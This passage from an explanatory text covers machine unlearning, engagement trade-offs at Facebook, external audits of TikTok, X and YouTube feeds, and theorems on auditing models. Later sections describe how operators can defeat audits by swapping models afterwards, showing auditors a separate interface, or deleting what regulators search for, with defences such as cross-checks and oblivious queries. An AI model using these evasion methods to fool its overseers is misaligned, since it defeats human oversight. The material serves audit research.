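Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from particular records. An operator might want this when a user asks it to delete their data, or when it discovers that fans planted a song in hundreds of playlists. Deleting the records isn't enough, because the parameters they helped to shape remain. Monolith, for example, deletes the vectors of users who have been inactive for long enough, but those users' past clicks have also affected the items' vectors and the shared network.

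A small example shows what unlearning has to do. Suppose a model describes a film with one number, q, and three users have rated it 5, 3 and 1. If each user's own number is fixed at 1 and λ, which keeps q small, is also 1, the model calculates

q = (5 + 3 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 2.25

If the user who gave the 5 leaves, q should become (3 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 1.33. The operator only has to subtract one rating and divide again. In a real system, however, the other users' numbers also depend on q, and other films' numbers depend on those users' numbers, so removing one person can slightly change all the numbers.

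The surest method is to retrain the whole model without the deleted data, but this takes a lot of computation if requests arrive every day. An operator can reduce this by dividing users into, say, ten groups, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. When someone leaves, the operator retrains only one model. But each model learns from fewer people, which matters a great deal in a recommender system because it relies on finding users with similar tastes. Putting similar users in the same group helps, though it may leave the groups unequal in size.

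A cheaper method estimates how far the deleted data moved the parameters and moves them back:

new parameters ≈ old parameters + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the prediction error on the deleted data, or how much that error changes as each parameter changes, and H is the curvature of the error on the remaining data. In the film example, g is 2.25 − 5 = −2.75 and H is 3, so q falls by 0.92 to 1.33, the right answer. The formula is exact here because the error is a quadratic function. For a neural network the formula is approximate, and H has so many entries that engineers have to approximate it too.

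Engineers can check whether deleting data from a model worked by comparing it with a model retrained without that data, usually on a smaller system where retraining is practical. They can also test whether the model still predicts the deleted records better than similar records it was never trained on. If it does, the deleted data probably still has some influence. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the influence is gone, because a better test might still detect some.

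An outsider has much less evidence. If a company deletes a user's history, that user's recommendations become impersonal at once, whether or not the history still influences the model. Even the model's parameters may not show whether that influence was removed. If three users all rate a film 3 and the model stores only the average, the stored value is 3 with or without any one of their ratings. An auditor would need records of the deletion process to know whether the company had removed a user's rating.

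Unlearning also can't undo what the data led other people to do. Suppose the planted song reached thousands of listeners before the company found it, and some added it to their own playlists. Removing the fans' playlists leaves those additions in the training data. They are genuine choices, but they resulted from a manipulated recommendation, and the company would have to decide whether to remove them too.

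### When a better feed costs engagement

Operators sometimes know how to reduce a problem but don't want to lose engagement by doing so. Facebook's 2018 formula included a prediction of how many people would comment on or share a post as it passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, relying less on this prediction for posts about health and civic affairs reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, then proposed extending it to other posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions".

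This made the problem hard to fix. The proposal was meant to stop the formula from rewarding harmful reshares, but those reshares earned points, so any success would have partly lowered the company's own measure. In August 2021, Facebook announced further tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

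Changing a feed can reduce how much people use the platform. The chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth. The Decoder reports that in the experiment that reordered X's feed in the browser, people who saw less political hostility spent slightly less time on the platform and gave slightly fewer likes. Companies sometimes accept such losses. Zuckerberg expected the 2018 change to reduce time on Facebook but to be good for the business in the long run.

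One part of a recommender system can also limit how well another works. A rule that ranks harmful posts lower depends on software that detects them, and Jackson reports that Facebook could catch most of them only by acting on low-confidence detections. Executives hesitated to do this because it meant lowering more posts that were harmless.

Facebook had a similar difficulty when it tried to treat political groups differently in recommendations. Its software struggled to classify groups less than two weeks old, including many that were spreading false claims about the 2020 election. The company therefore removed every group less than 21 days old from recommendations, including new groups for gardeners and dog owners. It withdrew some other restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they slowed the groups' growth too much.

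## Audits of outputs: what outsiders can and cannot establish

Outside auditors may not hear about changes like the ones Facebook made during the 2020 experiment, but they can record what a feed shows different accounts and compare the records. These comparisons are much better at showing that a feed treated some accounts differently than at showing why, or whether other users get the same treatment.

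Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. When researchers repeated audits of TikTok after about three years, some of the main results no longer held.

### Four ways to collect a feed's outputs

| Design | What researchers control | What they can't separate or see |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages | Where the software starts and which links it follows | What a user with a history would get |
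| Simulated accounts | The account's profile and behaviour | Whether real, long-standing users get similar results |
| Recruited users | Which feeds people see or what questions they answer | The effects of each person's earlier use of the platform |
| Data donation | Which records to compare | The system's choices from the user's own |

Scraping uses software to copy recommendations from public pages, often by starting at one video and following the links. Most of the YouTube studies in *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on problematic recommendations, took little account of personalisation. They showed which routes a person could take through the site, but not how likely real users were to take them.

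Some platforms also let researchers request posts through an official interface, or API, but it doesn't show them anybody's feed, and some posts disappear before researchers request them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports on TikTok videos that a simulated account recorded during the 2024 US election campaign. When researchers looked for the videos through the API the following spring, some were unavailable because of deletion, moderation or changes to account settings. An auditor who relied on the API could therefore miss a harmful video that moderators had removed after thousands of people saw it.

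Simulated accounts give researchers much more control, but they are expensive to run and rather artificial. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location over ten days, using new accounts with a single interest each. An operator that recognises test accounts could also treat them differently from real users.

A simulated account may not acquire the profile its script is meant to give it. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tried to create accounts that TikTok would treat as left-leaning or right-leaning. Watching partisan videos wasn't enough in a pilot test, so the accounts searched for partisan channels and watched 50 of their videos a day for three days. The researchers then checked each account's recommendations, and only 17 of the 20 accounts had the intended leaning.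 Without this check, the other three would have made differences between the two groups harder to detect.

Recruited users and data donors behave much more naturally than automated test accounts, but researchers can't choose their history on the platform. If a donor's feed is full of diet videos, the system may have pushed them or the donor may have been looking for them. People who agree to install a researcher's browser extension may also differ from those who refuse.

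None of these designs produces an obviously representative sample of a platform. *WhichTok?* (2026) compares manual collection, scraping and APIs on TikTok. It concludes that it is hard to tell whether any of the three can support general claims, because recommendations influence so much of what researchers find.

### How many videos and accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether TikTok shows more diet videos to accounts registered as female. One male and one female account each see 200 videos, and the true shares of diet videos are 10% and 15%. The auditor would expect 20 diet videos in one feed and 30 in the other, but chance could easily change both numbers. The standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

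√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The observed gap must be about twice as large, or 6.5 points, to be significant at the 5% level. The true gap is only 5 points, so the auditor would detect it about a third of the time. Even then, the audit would exaggerate it, because only gaps of more than 6.5 points would count as significant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor needs about 680 videos per account:

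(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This calculation assumes that the videos are independent, which they aren't, because a feed builds on the first few videos an account happens to watch. Suppose this early luck leads accounts with the same profile and behaviour to settle at different shares of diet videos, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference between one male and one female account would then stay above 7 points even if each watched a million videos.

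The solution is to use more accounts. If each account watches 200 videos, the auditor would need about 20 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Letting every account watch indefinitely would reduce that number only to about 16. Auditors with a fixed budget should therefore usually run many accounts for a short time rather than a few for a long time, as long as each runs long enough for personalisation to begin.

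Researchers can also measure chance variation directly by comparing accounts within the same group. Yan and Wu did this for the comments under 65 politically neutral TikTok videos. Nearly all the accounts saw the same top comments, whatever their politics. The order of the comments varied, and for some videos it varied significantly more between political groups than within them. If they had compared only one left-leaning account with one right-leaning account, they couldn't have distinguished a difference between the groups from chance variation.

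### Language models as test users on X

Morosini and colleagues wanted to make simulated accounts behave more realistically while still controlling them. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Their software sent the text of each post to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with a description of the person it should imitate. The model's output determined whether the account would like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

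The 14 descriptions, or personas, were based on US census data and a set of political types from the Pew Research Center. One was a young woman in Massachusetts with a high-school education and left-wing views. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty showed X the persona's own details, and the other 60 changed one detail each. For the young woman, 20 accounts had an older person's birth date, 20 had a man's name and 20 connected from California. The description given to GPT-4o stayed the same in all 80.

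This let the researchers estimate how changing a visible detail affects a feed when the user's way of behaving stays fixed:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is what the researchers measure in the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its expected value. S is the detail the platform can see, and s₀ and s₁ are its two values, such as ages 25 and 55. The behaviour policy, π, is the rule for how the account responds to each post. Comparing real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds would change both S and π, because the two groups also like different things.

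Personas that follow the same fixed policy can still act differently if X shows them different posts. If X shows the "older" account an angry post at the start and the persona likes it, X may show it more angry posts, and the researchers count those as an effect of the displayed age too. Their estimate therefore covers everything that follows from the changed detail. It can't show how much of the effect comes from X using age directly and how much comes from the feedback loop magnifying a small initial difference.

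Each account used both X's algorithmic For You feed and its chronological Following feed. The feeds showed more than 200,000 posts in total but only about 180 per account, so the strength of the design comes from the number of accounts.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
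| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The share of political posts rose by about 5.4 percentage points, a much bigger change in what the accounts saw.

The averages combine personas with very different results. For left-leaning personas, the For You feed had 80% more toxic posts than the Following feed, while right-leaning personas saw no significant difference. Both groups got over 20% more right-leaning posts in For You, and right-leaning personas also got 17% fewer left-leaning ones. These comparisons use only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, so the percentages could change considerably with a different set.

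The Following feed is also an imperfect baseline. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X had already influenced their chronological feeds. The For You feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison shows the effect of switching feeds rather than of ranking alone.

### When average effects hide individual ones

Changing the displayed age, gender or location had almost no consistent effect across all the personas. The researchers tested the effect of each on six features of the feed (the five in the table and the share of posts from widely followed authors), and only two of the 18 effects were statistically significant. Older profiles got slightly more toxic content from the algorithm, and profiles in more urban states got less polarising content. Neither effect remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

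X may ignore these details, or it may respond to them differently for different users. If an older birth date adds 3 points of political content for one persona and removes 3 points for another, the average effect is zero even though both feeds have changed.

Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects separately for each persona, which gave 252 results. By chance alone, about 13 would be significant at the 5% level, and they found 26. They also ran joint tests of whether a whole set of effects could plausibly be zero, and rejected that possibility for all six features. So profile details probably matter for some personas, but the audit can't reliably show which ones, because each estimate compares only 20 accounts with 20 others and roughly half of the significant results could be due to chance.

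If a regulator looking for discrimination checks only the average effect of gender, it might clear a system that treats women with certain interests quite differently from men with the same interests. Checking hundreds of subgroups could reveal such differences, but some will appear by chance, and the regulator would need either far more accounts or a second experiment to confirm what it finds.

The analysis may also have missed some effects of age. It combined personas that became older with personas that became younger, and it assumed that content changes steadily with age. It could therefore miss a difference if X treats people in their forties differently from both the young and the old.

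The comparison of profiles works even if GPT-4o imitates people imperfectly, because all the accounts of a persona share the same quirks. Realism matters more for the comparison of the two feeds. The software nudged the model to respond actively to at least one post in five, and if the model liked more angry posts than real people do, its For You feed would have become angrier than theirs. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history. The paper appeared in 2026, but its data describe X in the weeks after an election in 2024.

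### An earlier attempt to separate YouTube's influence from users' choices

If someone watches a lot of extreme videos on YouTube, the recommender system may have led them there, or they may have wanted the videos anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by asking what the person would have watched if they had simply followed the recommendations.

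They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Most came from people who watched a lot of far-right content, although such histories made up only about 1% of the total. For each one, four simulated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed a rule:

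- play the top recommendation beside the current video
- play a random video from the top 30 beside it
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist content and grew with the amount of far-right content in their viewing history. The researchers concluded that YouTube's recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

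They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusted when a user's interests changed. After watching 30 videos from a far-right user's history, an account switched to a centrist user's history. Within roughly 30 more videos, the recommendations beside the video were indistinguishable from a centrist user's. The homepage became neutral on average about as quickly, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. Starting with 120 far-right videos slowed the change on the homepage but not beside the video. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that recommendations beside a video depend mainly on the video playing.

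The method is a clear improvement on an audit that only follows recommendations, because it compares them with the person's own viewing. But that viewing isn't a pure measure of preference, since some of the 60 videos were probably recommendations that the person clicked, and earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. A list of recommendations can also be moderate on average and still contain the one extreme video that this user will choose. The experiment shows that blindly following YouTube's recommendations would have moderated these users' viewing, but it doesn't show that they would have watched the same videos on a site with no recommendations.

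It also describes YouTube as it was in early 2023. The company had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate the earlier version to test whether complaints about it were justified.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected for real users

Researchers can avoid artificial behaviour by comparing two feeds for the same real person at the same moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about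 them.

The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
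| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these differences were statistically significant. People valued the posts the algorithm selected slightly more overall, but they valued the political posts it selected less. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. An algorithm can therefore increase use without showing people more of the political posts they say they want.

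Milli and colleagues also tried re-ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but largely by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a better result.

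The comparison controls for which accounts each person followed that day, but not for the algorithm's earlier influence on those choices. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, so the study can't show whether those feelings lasted.

### What donated records add

Data donation lets researchers study ordinary use without asking people to rate every post. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 715 American X users install an extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds in September and October 2024. Participants also said how important they considered 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model identified which values each post expressed.

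The posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the same order of values and −1 the opposite order). But the values that X's algorithm made more prominent had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04).

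The researchers suggest that replies may be responsible. People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them. According to documentation from 2023, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often argue with posts that offend their values, the system may learn to show them more of those posts. In the donated data, the posts that Democrats replied to tended to express values they didn't share.

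This explanation is plausible but rests on little evidence. The analysis of participants' own behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested the cause. An experiment could assign some users to stop replying to posts they dislike and check whether their feeds improve.

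Donated records can also show what happens to people who are hard to simulate. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review article, describes a study by Griffiths and colleagues of more than a million videos from donated TikTok data. Users with eating disorders received disproportionately more videos about dieting, exercise and appearance, and more that promoted eating disorders, and their likes didn't explain the difference. This establishes a worrying pattern in what these users received, but likes are only one signal, and people with eating disorders may also watch such videos for longer. To find out whether TikTok would recommend as many of these videos to anyone who watched in the same way, researchers would need to control the viewing, for instance with the account-cloning method that Kaplan and colleagues used.

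### Why a difference is easier to find than to explain

Several audits have found that X, or Twitter before it, gave right-leaning content extra visibility. One explanation is that the company favours right-leaning politics. Another is that right-leaning accounts do more of whatever the algorithm rewards.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the data from Milli and colleagues to examine which accounts Twitter's algorithm made more visible. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and compared how many of them each account reached in the algorithmic and chronological timelines. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility from the algorithm, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification status and attention from Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. Accounts gained visibility if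 they posted more agitating content or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. Musk's own account appeared in 94 participants' chronological timelines and 179 participants' algorithmic ones.

This makes a simple rule favouring right-leaning accounts less likely, but those accounts were still more visible. If they are angrier and the algorithm promotes angry posts, readers still see more right-leaning posts. The analysis also doesn't prove that anger or Musk's attention caused the gains. Musk may have replied to accounts because the algorithm had already made them prominent in his feed.

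Even the direction of cause and effect can be unclear. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that Twitter's algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. The algorithm may have shown those tweets less because nobody liked them, or they may have received no likes because the algorithm showed them to so few people.

A bigger audit alone doesn't solve this problem. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with simulated accounts, which collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. Accounts that started by watching Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their side than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts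 did, and most of it attacked Democrats.

Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what TikTok would have shown if it had followed only likes, comments, views and other public metrics. The actual difference was much larger than the models predicted, which rules out some simple explanations. But TikTok also uses signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch, and the supply of videos may have differed between the parties. The researchers conclude that they can't determine the mechanism from their data.

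### What happened when researchers repeated TikTok audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tested whether earlier findings still held in January and February 2025. It repeated two audits of how actions such as watching, liking and following affect the feed, one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and one by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and used some measures from a third study.

The work took about nine person-months. The published code for one audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video. One original audit had built its accounts' interests around a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. The structure of the web pages changed several times during the study, and each change required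 repairs to the software.

TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit there.

Some findings no longer held:

| Question | Earlier audits | Repeat in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave alike? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching |
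| Does watching more than 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, if the account replays it several times |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the researchers found another explanation for part of the table. They used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Following a creator may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok never registered it.

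The earlier result could also have been wrong. In parts of the original work, accounts watched videos on their chosen topic for less time than other videos, which would make watching look less influential than it was. The choice of measure also mattered. Moving an account from the United States to another country usually changed its feed dramatically by a strict measure of shared hashtags, but much less by a looser measure that counted any matching hashtag.

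Most tests in the repeat study used one pair of accounts. The researchers ran a few of them twice and got similar results, but with so few accounts, chance could still explain some of the differences from the earlier audits. The study is therefore better evidence that audits are hard to repeat than that TikTok changed in any particular way.

### The claims an audit can support

An audit can show that a problem exists even if it covers only a small group. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) investigated parents' fears that YouTube was pushing children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian. Simulated child users who watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons were likely to get fewer Kyrgyz-language recommendations than new users who had watched nothing. A parent or regulator can act on this finding without knowing why it happens.

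But the same result doesn't show what YouTube does with minority languages elsewhere. When Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations from the Quran, and the researchers couldn't interpret this without knowing more about local concerns. They also point out that most audits take place in the United States or Western Europe and that auditors have to decide in advance which biases to look for. A clean result therefore doesn't rule out problems that nobody thought to test for.

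The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues shows how far the support for a claim depends on its wording:

| Claim | How well the audit supports it |
|---|---|
| In November 2024, these accounts got a larger share of toxic posts in For You than in Following | Very well, because the researchers recorded both feeds |
| Changing a profile detail changed the feed for some personas | Fairly well, though which personas is uncertain |
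| X users in general get more toxic posts in For You | Weakly, because the accounts were new and had only 14 personas |
| X favours right-leaning posts because of their politics | Not at all, because several mechanisms could produce the same feeds |
| The For You feed still does this | Not without a new audit |

Researchers can make an audit much easier to repeat by publishing their code and the recommendations they recorded, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* did. Anyone who repeats the audit can then check whether a different result comes from the software, the videos available at the time or the method of measurement. If none of these explains it, a change in the algorithm becomes much more likely.

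## Mathematical limits on auditing a system that can change its answers

Most audits of feeds assume that the operator treats test accounts like any others and does not change the system afterwards. To avoid a fine, an operator could answer an audit honestly and then change its model, or recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently from everyone else's.

Researchers have proved that if the operator can switch to any model, an audit guarantees only the answers to the exact questions the auditor asked, and choosing those questions cleverly doesn't help. If the operator can give auditors a separate version of the system, even a perfect result proves nothing about the version users get. Auditors can do better by using evidence the operator doesn't control or by hiding which answers they will check. Most of the theorems concern software that gives yes-or-no answers, so they apply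 only partly to feeds.

### Why an accurate audit may not last

Suppose a company's model decides which people in a fixed set of profiles will see a job advertisement, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats two groups equally. The auditor measures the gap between their rates of "yes" answers:

gap(h) = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 2)

where h is the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what happens if the company replaces h after the audit. They assume that the new model must repeat the old answers for S, the set of profiles the auditor queried, because the auditor could query those profiles again and notice any difference. The company can then switch to any model in

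H(h, S) = {h′ in H : h′(x) = h(x) for every x in S}

where H contains all the models the company is able to use. In words, H(h, S) is the set of models consistent with the answers given. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in this set has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

This is a much stricter standard than ordinary accuracy. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor already knows how the model treats one group, but the model could give any pattern of answers for the other. A small random sample can estimate the second group's rate to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence, however large the group is. But if the auditor queries no more than half of the group, its rate could later fall anywhere in a range at least 50 points wide.

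Knowing what kind of model the company uses can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor knows that the company shows the advertisement to everyone above some level of experience, and can rank 1,000 profiles by experience. The auditor can find the cut-off in ten queries by starting with the middle profile and repeatedly halving the remaining range, and the cut-off determines the answers for all 1,000 profiles. Yan and Zhang designed methods that use such knowledge of the model to choose each query based on earlier answers. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so they also offer a faster method that may need more queries.

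### When clever questions don't help

A modern machine-learning model is far more flexible than a single cut-off. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues considered the opposite extreme, in which the company's models can fit any pattern of answers at all. An answer about one profile then gives no information about any other. They prove that the later gap can lie anywhere in a range of width

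2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

Imagine two groups of 500 profiles. The auditor queries 100 in each, and the model answers "yes" for 40 of them in both groups.

| | Answers fixed by the audit | Lowest possible later rate | Highest possible later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 yes, 60 no | 40/500 = 8% | 440/500 = 88% |
| Group 2 | 40 yes, 60 no | 40/500 = 8% | 440/500 = 88% |

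The audit fixes 20% of the answers in each group, so each group's later rate can still be anywhere within a range of 0.8. The gap between the groups, which appeared to be zero, could therefore become anything from −0.8 to +0.8. The width of that range is 1.6, which matches the formula 2 − (0.2 + 0.2).

The formula depends on how many profiles the auditor queries in each group, but not on which ones, so a random sample constrains the company as much as the most carefully chosen one of the same size. The auditor can narrow the range only by querying more profiles, and would have to query 475 of the 500 in each group to reduce it to 0.1.

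If the company were honest, the same 200 queries would be fairly informative, with a sampling error of about 12 points either way. With 500,000 profiles in each group, that error would rise only to about 14 points, but the audit would hold the company to just 0.02% of its answers.

An auditor who mainly wants to protect one group can choose queries for that purpose, but this helps only up to a point. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove that the gap can still grow by at least

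(N − B)/s

where N is the number of answers the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of queries and s is the size of the larger group. Suppose 40% of each whole group gets a "yes", and the auditor wants to protect group 2. The company could widen the gap by changing 300 "no" answers in group 1 and 200 "yes" answers in group 2, so N is 500. With 200 queries, the gap can still grow by (500 − 200)/500, or 60 points, compared with 80 in the earlier example. But this selection leaves group 1 less protected. The gap in the other direction could now reach 100 points, and the total range would still be 1.6.

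These limits apply only when an audit finds no misconduct. If an auditor finds that a company showed the advertisement to 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, no later change to the model can undo that finding. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor can prove misconduct by observing it, but would have to check every possible input to prove its absence.

### How flexible ordinary models are

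Few real models could fit every possible pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues therefore tested common types, from linear models to combinations of decision trees, on data about exam results, reoffending and income. In each test, the auditor queried a random 10% of the profiles. With simple models on the two larger datasets, the gap could hardly change after the audit. With the most flexible models on the exam and income data, it could change by nearly as much as the theorem allows.

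On the reoffending and income data, the most accurate models were easy to audit. This is encouraging, because a company that cared only about accuracy would tend to choose them. But in most of the tests, the hardest model to audit was within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy, so the loss of accuracy wouldn't deter a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

### An audit interface certifies only itself

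The random-sampling theorem assumes that the company gives people with the audited profiles the same answers it gave the auditor. A company that gives auditors their own interface can show them different answers from the ones users get. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only one interface can't detect manipulation if the manipulated answers meet the fairness threshold.

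The proof has two cases. If no possible set of answers to the auditor's queries would meet the threshold, every company fails, and the auditor can't distinguish fair companies from unfair ones. If some set would meet it, the company can return those answers whatever its real system does, and a fair and honest company might have given the same ones. The audit therefore certifies only the interface, not the system that users encounter, even if the auditor queries all 1,000 profiles.

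Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite differences that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The differences may not have been deliberate, since an interface can also be faulty or out of date. Researchers could not have found them by querying the official interface alone.

### Comparing the audit with what users see

Auditors can guard against this by getting some answers from a source that the company can't tailor to them, such as its public website. But that source rarely matches the audit interface perfectly. For example, a hiring tool's audit interface might have a gender field while the public application form has only a name field, so the auditor has to guess gender from the name.

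Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. In their test, the guess was right 94.2% of the time, so wrong guesses alone would give an honest company about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. The chance of getting more than 12 this way is less than 5%, so the auditor could treat 13 or more as evidence of manipulation.

A simulation tested this on a company that predicted people's incomes. The company's real model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold. The company altered enough answers to reach the threshold, so an auditor with one source would have passed it. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checks detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 cross-checks were enough to detect it every time, but left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

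The method relies on the company not recognising the auditor on its public site. The auditor also has to estimate the rate of innocent mismatches from independent evidence, because a company that supplied the rate could exaggerate it until its manipulation looked like ordinary error.

For a feed, donated data or simulated accounts could serve as the second source, but matching the two sources would be much harder. Researchers repeated earlier TikTok audits in 2025 and found that the feeds of two accounts that behaved alike were only about 10% similar. The auditor would have to compare overall patterns, such as the share of diet videos, and use enough accounts to allow for chance.

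### Knowing which answers to expect

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what honest answers should look like. To audit a moderation system, for example, the auditor could collect posts and have people label the ones that break the rules. If the system's answers differ from these labels more than a competent model's would, the company may have altered the answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking a company's answers against the labels an auditor expects can work only if the auditor keeps those labels private. A company that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that are both fair and unsurprising whenever such answers exist. A public dataset is therefore a poor basis for the check. The expectations also have to be right, or the auditor may accuse an honest company.

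Private labels may also not help the auditor when they show no gap between the groups, because altering the model's answers to close its gap then tends to bring those answers closer to the labels. In the mathematical model that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use, the auditor has no chance of detecting the change in this case. The chance of detection rises as the gap in the labels grows relative to the error the auditor tolerates.

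In experiments with photographs and employment records, the company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Making more queries eventually prevented this for one easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the other tests, the company could still hide part of the gap from an auditor who made up to 5,000 queries.

This approach suits moderation better than ranking, because nobody can say which video a particular user should see next. An auditor might reasonably expect a gardening fan to get some gardening videos, but that would leave the operator largely free to choose the rest of the feed.

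### When the operator can see the questions

An operator can also respond to an investigation by changing only what investigators are likely to find. Meta's Ad Library is a database that regulators and researchers can search for fraudulent advertisements. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to investigate scams, repeatedly run the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites this as a case of a company avoiding a crackdown without paying for systematic checks on advertisers.

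In Meta's defence, deleting a scam advertisement protects people from it, whatever prompted the company to look. But if a company removes scams more thoroughly from the results of regulators' searches than from everything else, those results no longer show how common scams are on the platform.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to audit a model without revealing which answers the auditor will check:

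1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate profiles.
2. The company records its model's answer for every candidate and makes a cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. The auditor reads the answers for a random subset using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing which ones.

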